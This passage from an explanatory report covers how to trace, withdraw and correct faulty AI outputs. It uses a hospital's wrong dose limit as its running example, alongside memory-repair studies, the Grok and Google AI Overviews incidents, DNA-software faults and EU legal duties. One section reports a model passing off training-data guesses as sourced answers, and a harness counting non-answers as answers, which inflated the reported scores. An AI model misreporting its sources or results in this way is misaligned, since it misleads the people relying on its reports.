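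Choudhary therefore checked the support sets by re-derivation, as in the example of the wolves in Duisburg. The model tried five times to re-derive each item whose recorded support included deleted evidence, using only the surviving evidence. An item counted as alive if at least four attempts reproduced it, and as dead if at most one did. Choudhary left out items that were reproduced two or three times.

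The table gives the results for two deletions. One removed the 61 retracted papers, and the other removed every statement that used a type of relation judged unsound. In each cell, the figure for the retracted papers comes first.

| What the support sets covered | Items affected | Agreed with re-derivation | Wrongly kept | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 21; 29 | 68.4%; 84.6% | 21.1%; 11.5% | 10.5%; 3.8% |
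| Summaries, with one list for all their sentences | 7; 25 | 33.3%; 36.4% | 66.7%; 63.6% | 0%; 0% |
| Summaries, with sets that each support the whole text | 7; 26 | 100%; 90.5% | 0%; 0% | 0%; 9.5% |
| Single sentences | 62; 124 | 100%; 87.6% | 0%; 4.1% | 0%; 8.3% |

The summaries in the second row failed because of how the system stored their support. The model had listed evidence for each sentence, but the system put everything in one list and treated every set as enough for the whole summary. A set that supported one sentence could therefore keep a summary in which every other sentence had lost its evidence. If $S_{j,i}$ is a support set for sentence $j$ and $D$ is the deleted evidence, the correct rule is

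$$\text{the summary survives }D\iff\text{for every sentence }j,\ S_{j,i}\cap D=\varnothing\text{ for some }i.$$

The hospital's answer from day 41 included a dose and food advice. If the whole answer had a single list of sources, the dose would stay in place after guidelines A and B were both gone, because the patient leaflet, which supports only the food advice, would still be on the list. Keeping a separate record for each claim prevents this.

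Asking the model for sets that each supported the whole summary removed the leakage, but mainly because the model stopped listing alternatives. Software following these sets would therefore delete every affected summary. With one list per sentence, the software could delete individual sentences instead. All 28 summaries affected by the second deletion then kept some text, as did five of the seven affected by the retractions.

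The change also led the model to write 857 sentences averaging 7 words, compared with 181 averaging 16 words before. Short sentences make narrow claims that are easier to support, but a doctor might find a summary made of them harder to read.

Applying these error rates to the 490 candidate answers roughly estimates the hospital's results. At the merge rates for the retracted papers, support sets would wrongly clear about 103 answers and needlessly withdraw about 51. Precision would be 79% and recall 66%, which is no better than searching by citation. At the sentence rates for the second deletion, precision would be 87% and recall 93%. The merge rates come from only 19 decided cases, and none of the tests involved answers to users.

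#### Effect on searches

Choudhary also measured how often a search of the graph returned dead items. A query counted as contaminated if its first ten results included at least one item that re-derivation had classified as dead.

| Cleanup | Contaminated queries, retracted papers | Contaminated queries, unsound relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| Delete only claims taken directly from the withdrawn evidence | 28.0% | 36.8% |
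| Follow all the support sets | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follow them, but delete every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

According to Choudhary, current systems follow the policy in the second row, which barely helps because most of the damage is in the derived links and summaries. The last policy kept at least 99.8% of the results that a perfect cleanup would have returned.

The much simpler policy of deleting every item with any recorded connection to the withdrawn evidence also did well, removing all the contamination and losing at most 1.6 percentage points of the good results. So in this graph, support sets mainly saved a small amount of sound material. They might save more where many sources repeat the same facts, as clinical guidelines often do.

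#### How far the results carry over

The pattern held in further tests, though the error rates varied a lot. Over ten random deletions, the model's support sets wrongly kept 18.1% of merges and 41.3% of summaries with a single list. In a graph of 150 US Supreme Court opinions, under the two kinds of deletion, the sets agreed with re-derivation 80.0% and 76.2% of the time for merges, and 43.8% and 12.5% of the time for summaries. When Claude Opus built the medical graph instead of Sonnet, the share of summaries wrongly kept fell to 8.3% for the retracted papers but was still 50.0% for the unsound relation. An operator would have to measure the rates for its own model and prompts.

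These rates measure what the model would still write, not whether the surviving sources support it. Both models also come from the same company, and the searches matched only keywords, so they could miss a dead item that someone could reach by following links through the graph.

One fault in the study came from the software rather than the model's reasoning. The software saved a usage-limit message as a valid model answer and returned it for 1,123 prompts. Two builds then produced graphs with nothing extracted from the abstracts. A simple check that rejects empty graphs detected the fault, which re-derivation couldn't have done.

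### States between keeping and withdrawing

Doyle's system labels each belief either "in" or "out". The safety officer may want a middle category for an answer that has lost one source but may still be right. In PACMI, Wang and colleagues use four states.

| State | Meaning | Possible use at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Supports current answers | No known connection to the error |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that changed | The 200 answers that support sets clear |
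| Historical-only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | A past decision that used the wrong limit |
| Superseded | States a value that newer evidence replaced | A stored note giving the old limit |

In the PACMI example, one stored memory supports a claim about a hotel, and a booking decision uses that claim. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out on 10 January. PACMI marks the old memory as superseded, the claim as needing verification and the decision as historical-only. A similar memory that doesn't depend on the old one stays active, although a search for similar text might have picked it up.

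An item's new state depends on the type of link that reaches it. A "supports" link marks the item "needs verification", and a "used by" link marks it "historical-only". If several links reach the same item, it gets the stronger state. These rules don't check whether the item has another source, so they can replace the tracing step but not the test for surviving support.

PACMI also needs the links in advance. Wang and colleagues supplied them by hand in all 100 test cases, and the correct states followed automatically from the links. PACMI marked every affected memory correctly, but they point out that this only confirms that the software follows its rules. No case included a dependent item that should have survived, so the test couldn't show whether PACMI withdraws too much.

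The benefit for final answers was also uncertain. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 questions, compared with 11 when it didn't pass changes on to dependent memories, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories and the model usually received the new evidence, so it could often answer correctly without the states.

### When one clean source is enough

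*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing support test. Its method, dependency-guided rollback, starts from an agent's failed run and a list of memories already known to be faulty. Software traces every step that recorded links connect to those memories, ignoring steps that merely came later. It then keeps a step if at least one of its direct sources is outside the affected group. A user's message doesn't count as a source, because it may prompt a step without confirming it. A step kept this way can't be used to justify keeping other affected steps, which prevents circular support.

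The test is deliberately lenient. It keeps a plan that sets both a destination and a budget if the plan has one clean source, even if that source supports only the destination. A single list of support for a whole summary has the same weakness. In the main benchmark, the test kept 141 of 143 memories derived from faulty ones, and the software set none of them aside.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. It recovered the correct answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. When they asked a fresh agent with the repaired memory the last question again, 26.6% of the recovered answers failed, compared with 12.1% for the model-judged repair. For outdated records, 78.1% failed again. So a hospital shouldn't assume its stored notes are clean just because the assistant has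 corrected one answer.

Removing the support test raised recovery slightly, to 88.0%, but reduced the share of sound memories that were kept from 100% to 98.6% and made the agent repeat about 25% more steps. Repeating nearly the whole run cut the repeat failures to 7.1%, but needed 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7. All these figures come from single runs. On 50 tasks adapted from another benchmark, most with several faulty memories, recovery was 68.0%.

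### Withdraw first, then restore

Doctors can still read the affected answers while they are being checked for support. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes everything linked to the faulty source from use before checking or repairing any of it. An item can return only when its replacement passes a test and the repaired versions of any affected items it depends on are ready. This is the same order as in delete-and-rederive, but a repair step replaces the logical derivation.

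Without the initial withdrawal, the method took about half as long to complete the repair, but every affected item stayed in use until then. For a wrong dose limit, withdrawing the items first is clearly better, even though the repair takes longer.

Some items may not be worth repairing. If $w_i$ is the value of repairing item $i$, $c_i$ is its cost, and $x_i$ is 1 if the system repairs it and 0 if not, the system chooses the items that give

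$$\max_x\sum_i(w_i-\lambda c_i)\,x_i,\qquad x_i\le x_j\ \text{whenever item } i \text{ needs item } j.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the weight given to cost. Suppose rebuilding the May summary has value 1 and cost 4, and repairing an answer that needs it has value 3 and cost 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the summary scores $1-2=-1$, so it isn't worth rebuilding by itself. The answer scores $3-0.5=2.5$. Together they score 1.5, so the system should repair both. A system that scored each item separately might reject the summary and so lose the answer. Zhao and colleagues find the best combination exactly with a standard network algorithm.

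On two benchmarks of agents with memory, the method restored 91 to 94% as many items as attempting every possible repair did, at 57 to 76% of the cost. But it restored only 5.1 to 45.1% of the items it could consider for repair, so most of the withdrawn material stayed withdrawn. Six existing memory systems, which don't trace dependent items, left 69.8 to 94.3% of the affected items in use.

The quality of the replacement test also mattered. In one experiment, a test that checked only an item's format let through 88.6% of the bad replacements, a test of whether tasks still worked let through 29.8%, and the full set of tests let through none. A rewritten dose recommendation could likewise have the correct format but the wrong dose.

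#### Missing links

None of these methods can withdraw an item that has no recorded link to the faulty source. When Zhao and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. Removing 5% left 61.8% in use. These figures are consistent with the software needing all of about 19 links to find an item, since $1-0.99^{19}$ is about 17% and $1-0.95^{19}$ is about 62%.

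The hospital's chains are shorter. With two links between guideline A and an answer, losing 1% of links at random would hide about 2% of such answers. But some links affect far more answers than others. If the log doesn't connect the May summary to guideline A, the search misses all 60 affected answers based on the summary, and recall falls from 100% to 80%. The safety officer should check the sources of widely used summaries before those of single answers.

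*MemTX* (2026) has the same limit and can't repair anything whose derivation the system never recorded. It handles each type of item differently. It revokes beliefs, sets summaries aside until the system can rebuild them from surviving sources, and reverses actions where possible.

A descendant may also be something other than text, such as a KV cache, which stores the intermediate results of a model's reading of a prompt. Software saves time by reusing the cache when the same text appears again. *PLACEMEM* (Ganguly, 2026) gives each memory and the caches made from it one shared, versioned identity, so that correcting the memory also blocks its caches and summaries. In a 48-turn trial with a mock model, reuse served outdated material 17 times without this blocking and never with it. In a small test with a tiny real model (230 million parameters), the version with blocking correctly answered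 all 27 questions asked after a correction, while the version without it answered none correctly. These questions only tested whether the model received the right summary.

No log could have recorded the link when a later event makes an item wrong without mentioning it, as in the *STALE* cases. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a changed destination makes a stored train recommendation useless. Their software makes a broad list of events that might affect each stored item, and a model then decides whether each event invalidates the item. The hospital could similarly search all 10,000 answers for the drug's name, then have a model or a pharmacist check whether each match relies on the old limit. This would also find answers that came from the model's weights.

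### Repairing stored notes or reading the sources again

The system needs this repair work only because it stores conclusions drawn from its sources. It could instead read the current sources each time. Chu compared how many tokens the two approaches use, with the same two models and intensive-care records as in the replacement tests. This time the system withdrew a document after the model had first used it, and Chu counted all the tokens needed to build the memory, repair it and answer from it.

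Repairing only the affected notes took 5 to 10 times less compute than rebuilding them all. But on short records, rereading the sources took less than either. For 20 patients whose records were not used to develop the test, Qwen2.5-7B used an average of 1,827 tokens to reread the documents, compared with 7,375 when the system repaired its notes and 9,717 when it rebuilt them. The extracted facts and summaries were longer than the original records, so the model had more to read each time.

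Repeated use could in principle recover the cost of building a memory. If $F$ is the extra cost of building and repairing it, the total difference after $k$ uses is

$$\Delta C(k)=F+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(U_j^{\text{memory}}-U_j^{\text{rereading}}\right),$$

where each $U_j$ is the number of tokens needed for use $j$. Memory becomes cheaper only if each use costs less than rereading. In 11 of 12 combinations of model, record size and method, each use cost more, so no amount of reuse would have helped. In the twelfth, memory saved 12.6 tokens per use but had cost 8,213 tokens more at the start, so it would take about 652 uses to break even.

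The result changed when Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens by adding laboratory results and nursing charts that the task wasn't allowed to use. Memory then took fewer total tokens than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Part of the saving came from losing information, because in the two longest settings the models reached their output limit in 225 of 520 extractions from the added documents. Rereading only the permitted sources took the fewest tokens at every length, and at 10,000 tokens it needed about 5% as many over 20 uses as rereading everything. The test's design largely produced that advantage, since all the added text was irrelevant to the task.

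After a withdrawal, the methods differed mainly in how many tokens they used. No method listed the withdrawn drug in 288 uses, because each had removed the document and any notes based on it before the next question. The samples were small, with 3 to 20 patients per condition, and Chu did not measure prices or waiting time.

Rereading would also have made tracing easier for the hospital, a benefit Chu did not measure. If the assistant had retrieved page 12 each time instead of storing a summary in May, the logged prompts for the other 90 answers would have included the page, and one search for its hash would have found all 300 affected answers.

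## How are outputs withdrawn once people and other systems have used them?

A pharmacist can now confirm which of the 490 candidate answers gave advice based on the wrong limit. Some of these answers were never used, but others have been copied into letters, prescriptions and other organisations' files, which don't change when the hospital corrects its own record. For each affected answer, the hospital has to decide what to do and then find the copies.

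### Five possible actions

| Action | When it fits | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | Displaying it does harm, or the law requires erasure | Remove copies that other people hold |
| Mark it as withdrawn | Somebody may have relied on it | Warn a person who has an unmarked copy |
| Replace it | Somebody has established the right answer | Undo what people did because of the old one |
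| Notify the recipient | Somebody might still act on it, or already has | Help if nobody reads the message |
| Reopen the decision | A decision that relied on it still has effects | Happen quickly for thousands of cases |

Withdrawing one answer may take several of these steps. Dr K. pasted answer ans-004512 into discharge letter 5512, so the patient may be taking 40 mg a day. The hospital should first phone the patient's family doctor, who can check the prescription and change it. A pharmacist can do the paperwork an hour later by writing the correct answer under a new identifier, marking the old one as withdrawn and sending an amended letter. If Dr K. had read the answer but prescribed 20 mg anyway, marking the answer as withdrawn would be enough.

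Reopening a decision takes the most work because somebody has to judge what the doctor would have done without the faulty answer. In the counterfactual test, an operator can investigate the same question about a model by running it again, which isn't possible with a doctor.

### Why the old text stays in the file

When a hospital withdraws a model's output, it should keep the original wording in the patient's file and add the date of the withdrawal, the reason, the person who decided it and the identifier of the replacement. Suppose a doctor gave a patient 40 mg of a drug because the model recommended it, and the patient was harmed. If the hospital later overwrote "40 mg" with "20 mg", an investigator reading the file might conclude that the doctor had ignored correct advice.

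If the text of a withdrawn answer is kept, somebody may use it again. Models often acted on revoked notes when the notes' status wasn't included, so the assistant's search should leave out withdrawn answers. A person who opens a withdrawn answer should see that it was withdrawn before they see the dose.

*Beyond Memory* (Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a case in which old records let a team correct its own results. Two researchers and their AI coding agents were building a program that reads company websites and answers the same 20 questions about each company. They recorded their experiments in a shared wiki where, by convention, people amend pages but never delete them. Two experiments, each on a different manufacturer, had reported answers to all 20 questions.

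In a later test, the program listed "Prior knowledge" of the company as part of the source for an answer. The model couldn't read the evidence on the page, so it had filled the gap with what it had learned in training. One of the researchers then found that the program had been counting any response as an answer, including "not visible on this page".

The wiki stored the earlier results for each question, so the researcher could audit them without rerunning anything. A search of the saved responses for hedging phrases reduced the two claimed scores from 20 out of 20 to 14 and 12. The team then corrected the program and repeated both experiments, scoring 18 out of 20 on each. Those two scores describe new outputs from a changed program, so only the 14 and 12 are corrections of the old outputs.

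The team kept the original claims beside the audit and the new results. Moreira and Sweet contrast this with LLM Wiki v2, a similar tool that replaces outdated claims with newer ones. In their view, replacing old claims makes the page clearer for current readers, while keeping them lets later readers learn from the mistake. A hospital can do both by showing doctors only the new answer and keeping the old one where auditors can find it.

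The account comes from the project's own members, and the project's records are private. The audit may also have missed errors, because a search for hedging phrases wouldn't catch an answer the model gave confidently from memory, which was the problem that prompted the audit.

### One answer in a letter, a memory and a training set

Discharge letter 5512 goes to the family doctor's clinic. Suppose the clinic's own AI system reads the letter and stores the note "patient's limit is 40 mg". A year later, a company collects letters from many clinics, removes the names and reference numbers, and trains a medical model on the text.

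| Where the dose is | What connects it to the answer | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge letter 5512 | The hospital's record of Dr K.'s edits | The hospital |
| The clinic's stored note | The letter's number, if the clinic's system saved it as the source | The clinic, once the hospital tells it |
| The company's training set | Only the wording | The company, if it still has the text and knows what to look for |
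| The new model's weights | No usable record | The developer, by correcting the model |

No single organisation can see the whole chain. The hospital knows that it sent the letter but can't search the memory of the clinic's system. The clinic can find the note, but must then repeat the hospital's work by looking for summaries and recommendations that its own system derived from the note. An amended letter won't start that search automatically. If the clinic's system reads the letter as one more document, it may store "limit is 20 mg" next to the old note.

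Tracing normally stops at the training set, because removing the patients' identities also removes the link to the letter. The company could search for the drug's name near "40 mg", but it would also find sentences that never came from the hospital. Once training is over, the new model can give the wrong dose to people who have never heard of the hospital or guideline A. The operators serving them would have to discover the error themselves.

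The trail can also end much earlier, because Dr K. may remember the figure and prescribe 40 mg to the next patient without opening the assistant. No log would record the connection. The hospital should therefore tell Dr K. about the error directly, as well as amending the letter. It should also search its prescriptions for doses above the correct limit, which finds patients at risk however the wrong figure got into their prescriptions.

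### Deleted posts and hidden summaries

Copies cause the same trouble when an output is public. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the code behind Grok, its chatbot that replies to users on the social network X. The change restored outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to the team's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. These included one not to avoid politically incorrect statements, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

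X deleted some of Grok's offensive posts several hours later, according to an Agence France-Presse report in ARY News, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). The company also limited Grok to image replies for a time, according to PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025). xAI then removed the outdated instructions and published the new ones.

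Removing the instructions was an in-context correction and affected only later posts. The times in the team's statement define the set of earlier posts to withdraw. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, so everything Grok posted between then and about 3 p.m. the next day is suspect, including milder posts that nobody complained about.

Deletion was a sensible choice here, because the abuse spread further the longer the posts stayed up. But it didn't remove copies such as the screenshots that the fact-checking site PolitiFact later used to describe the deleted posts. A person who sees such a screenshot can't tell from it that X has taken the post down. The screenshots also let journalists check what Grok had written, which nobody outside the company could otherwise have done after the deletion.

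In January 2026, Google stopped showing AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results, for some health searches, such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The *Guardian* had found that some summaries listed normal ranges for these tests without explaining that the values depend on a patient's age, sex and ethnicity, among other things. A person with liver disease could have wrongly concluded that their result was normal.

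Reworded searches could still bring up the removed summaries. Reporters who typed "LFT reference range", using the abbreviation for liver function test, initially still got a summary, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust raised the same problem in Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Google had apparently blocked summaries for particular questions, even though the fault was in the answers. If the hospital blocked only "What is the daily limit?", a doctor who asked for the maximum dose per day might still get the answer "40 mg".

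Google also disputed that the summaries were wrong. In Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026), a spokesperson said the company's clinicians had found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. This doesn't answer the complaint, which was mainly about missing context. A table of ranges can match a good website exactly and still mislead a patient who reads it without its explanation.

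Hiding a summary also doesn't help somebody who read it in December and cancelled a follow-up appointment. To warn such readers, Google would have to record who saw each summary and then contact people about their past health searches, which would raise privacy problems.

### Marks that readers never see

Scientific journals have long faced the same problem. A journal that retracts a paper normally keeps it online, marked as retracted, so that readers can still see the original claims. Researchers still cite retracted papers, however. Some work from a copy they saved before the retraction, or take the reference from another paper, and neither the copy nor the other paper changes when the journal marks the original. The earlier tests showed that language models often miss retractions too.

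A withdrawn answer is harder to connect to its withdrawal notice than a retracted paper, which has a title, named authors and usually a permanent identifier. A sentence that a doctor pastes into a letter has an identifier only if the hospital's software added one and the doctor copied it too. The hospital should therefore send corrections to the people who received the answers, instead of relying on them to check its database for a withdrawal mark.

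The public DNA laboratory in the Australian state of Queensland began checking almost 1,000 statements from the previous three years after one of its scientists noticed a typing error in a statement while giving evidence in court. Wuth's *Scandal-hit DNA laboratory audits hundreds of cases* reports that 10 to 15% of the first 300 contained mistakes such as a wrong date or case number. For every error it had found by then, the laboratory sent the police and the Director of Public Prosecutions the case number and a corrected statement, so they didn't have to work out which cases were affected.

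### Recalculating DNA results after a software fault

An error in a typed date is easy to correct from the original file, but a fault in the calculation is closer to the hospital's problem. Laboratories use the program STRmix to interpret samples containing DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not.

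In December 2014, Queensland's health department pointed out a case that revealed a fault in the program. The developers issued a corrected version within a week and notified all their customers, according to a statement by STRmix (2016). The fault could occur only when a laboratory had assigned a mixture to three or four people and several other conditions held. Laboratories could therefore search their past calculations for those conditions and recalculate the few that matched.

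| | South Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Past results | About 17,000 calculations | About 3,700 profiles |
| Results selected for review | 15 | 7 |
| Statements sent out again | 5 | 0 |

In South Australia, every recalculated ratio moved in the defendant's favour. The largest change was from about 12.6 million to about 500,000, and most were much smaller. STRmix relies partly on random sampling, so two runs of the same version also differ slightly, and the developers attribute at least some of the changes to this. Random sampling also makes replay unreliable for a language model, but the laboratories using STRmix had first narrowed thousands of results down to a handful.

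The two laboratories handled small changes differently. South Australia sent five corrected statements for transparency. New Zealand's laboratory found that the evidence in two cases had dropped one level on its verbal scale of strength, judged in context that neither change was significant, and sent nothing. It may have been right about the science, but a defence lawyer can't challenge a judgement she never hears about, and seven short letters would have taken little work.

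STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, a later list of faults, reports that very few ratios changed outside Queensland. Neither document gives a number for Queensland, and both say that a press report on the fault contained errors. The figures above are therefore the developers' own and exclude Queensland, where the fault came to light.

The list is nevertheless a good model for a notice about faulty software. It gives the affected versions for each fault and, in most cases, the conditions in which the fault appears. One fault affected only calculations started between midnight and 1 a.m., when the program reused the same random seed. Another could change a setting without warning, but the program's report showed the value used, so a laboratory could find the affected results in its own files. A third returned by accident in later versions after the developers had corrected it, which is a reason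 to keep checking after an error is fixed.

A model provider could publish a similar list with checkpoints, dates and known triggers. But a language model's errors seldom occur under such clearly defined conditions. For example, a provider cannot tell from a version number whether an answer drew on guideline A.

### Thousands of decisions to reopen

A separate fault in Queensland led to far more work. Between 2018 and June 2022, the state laboratory did not fully test samples below a certain threshold. Up to 10% of the samples it had classed as insufficient might have given a useful result with further testing, according to InDaily Queensland's *Rough justice* (2022). Some of those results might have changed the outcome of a trial.

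The authorities first had to correct the statements that courts had received. Mondaq's *Dodgy DNA testing casts doubt on thousands of criminal convictions* reports that the laboratory was about halfway through this task when it had sent out new statements in more than 600 of 1,260 cases. They also had the much larger task of finding out whether the missing evidence mattered. After two public inquiries, about 37,000 criminal cases needed review, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Over 100,000 DNA evidence samples must be re-tested in Australia*, though Wuth puts the number at about 30,000. Prosecutors are examining potentially affected cases back to 2006, according to Legal Aid Queensland's *DNA Historic Case Review*.

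It made sense to treat correcting the old statements differently from retesting the samples. The statements described samples as insufficient when further testing might have worked, so the wording was unreliable even where a new test would find nothing. Retesting a sample and reopening a trial take far more work than correcting a sentence, so a review led by lawyers was to decide which samples to retest first. The hospital could likewise amend every affected letter but offer new consultations first to patients who still take the drug.

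### Which legal duties reach a single answer

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers such as the hospital. These duties start on the same dates as the logging duties, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 20* page.

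A provider could satisfy this article by retraining the model and writing to the hospital, even if all 10,000 earlier answers stayed unchanged. The letter would still give the safety officer a reason to start looking. But she may never receive one if the only fault was in a guideline that the hospital itself had added to the index, because the provider could then reasonably say that its system complied with the Act throughout.

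Under the GDPR's *Article 19 Notification obligation regarding rectification or erasure of personal data*, an organisation that corrects or erases somebody's personal data must tell every recipient to whom it disclosed that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, it must also say who the recipients were. A dose in a patient's discharge letter is the patient's personal data, so if the hospital corrects it under the GDPR, it must tell the clinic that received the letter.

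This duty can apply to a single sentence in a letter, but it has gaps. It doesn't cover an email from one doctor to another saying "the daily limit is 40 mg", because the email contains no patient's data, although it may do just as much harm. The duty also passes from one organisation to the next. The hospital must inform the clinic, and anyone who received the data from the clinic depends on the clinic to correct its own copy and pass the message on. The rule may not apply to the company's training set if the letters in it no longer identify anyone. A hospital that kept no list of recipients might argue that finding them would take disproportionate effort, which would be hard to argue if it had logged each one.

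If the assistant counts as a medical device, rules on device corrections also apply, though they mostly concern the product. In the EU, a manufacturer that acts to reduce a serious risk from a device already in use informs the device's users through a field safety notice. The US definition of a correction is broader and can include monitoring patients while the device stays in place. This monitoring could include patients affected by a wrong answer, but the manufacturer would usually need the hospital's records to identify them.

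None of these three sets of rules clearly requires the hospital to withdraw a general dose table that its assistant wrote for a ward noticeboard. The hospital's duty to care for its patients is probably a stronger reason to take the table down.

### When more notices correct fewer errors

Reviewing all 490 candidate answers takes up hospital pharmacists' time, and sending 490 warnings takes up doctors' attention. People who get many false alarms start to ignore the real ones, which is known as alarm fatigue.

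The earlier figures show how little it takes to cancel the benefit of a wider warning. Of the 290 answers with no intact support set, 270 were affected, compared with only 30 of the other 200. Suppose doctors act on a share $a_{290}$ of the warnings if the hospital sends 290, and on a share $a_{490}$ if it sends all of them. The wider mailing corrects more answers only if

$$300\,a_{490}>270\,a_{290},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{a_{490}}{a_{290}}>0.9.$$

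If the extra warnings cut the share from 80% to 70%, doctors correct 210 answers instead of 216 and also deal with more false alarms.

The hospital could avoid most of this trade-off by sending the 290 warnings immediately and having a pharmacist read the other 200 answers before sending warnings about any of them. At six minutes per answer, the review would take 20 hours, and doctors would then receive about 30 more warnings, nearly all of them justified. Each warning should name the patient, quote the wrong sentence and give the correct dose, so that the doctor can act on it without opening another system.

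A patient who may be taking twice the safe dose today should not have to wait 20 hours. If prescription records show that one of the 200 patients still takes the drug, the pharmacist should phone them before reading the answer. If the answer turns out to be correct, the call will have wasted only a few minutes.
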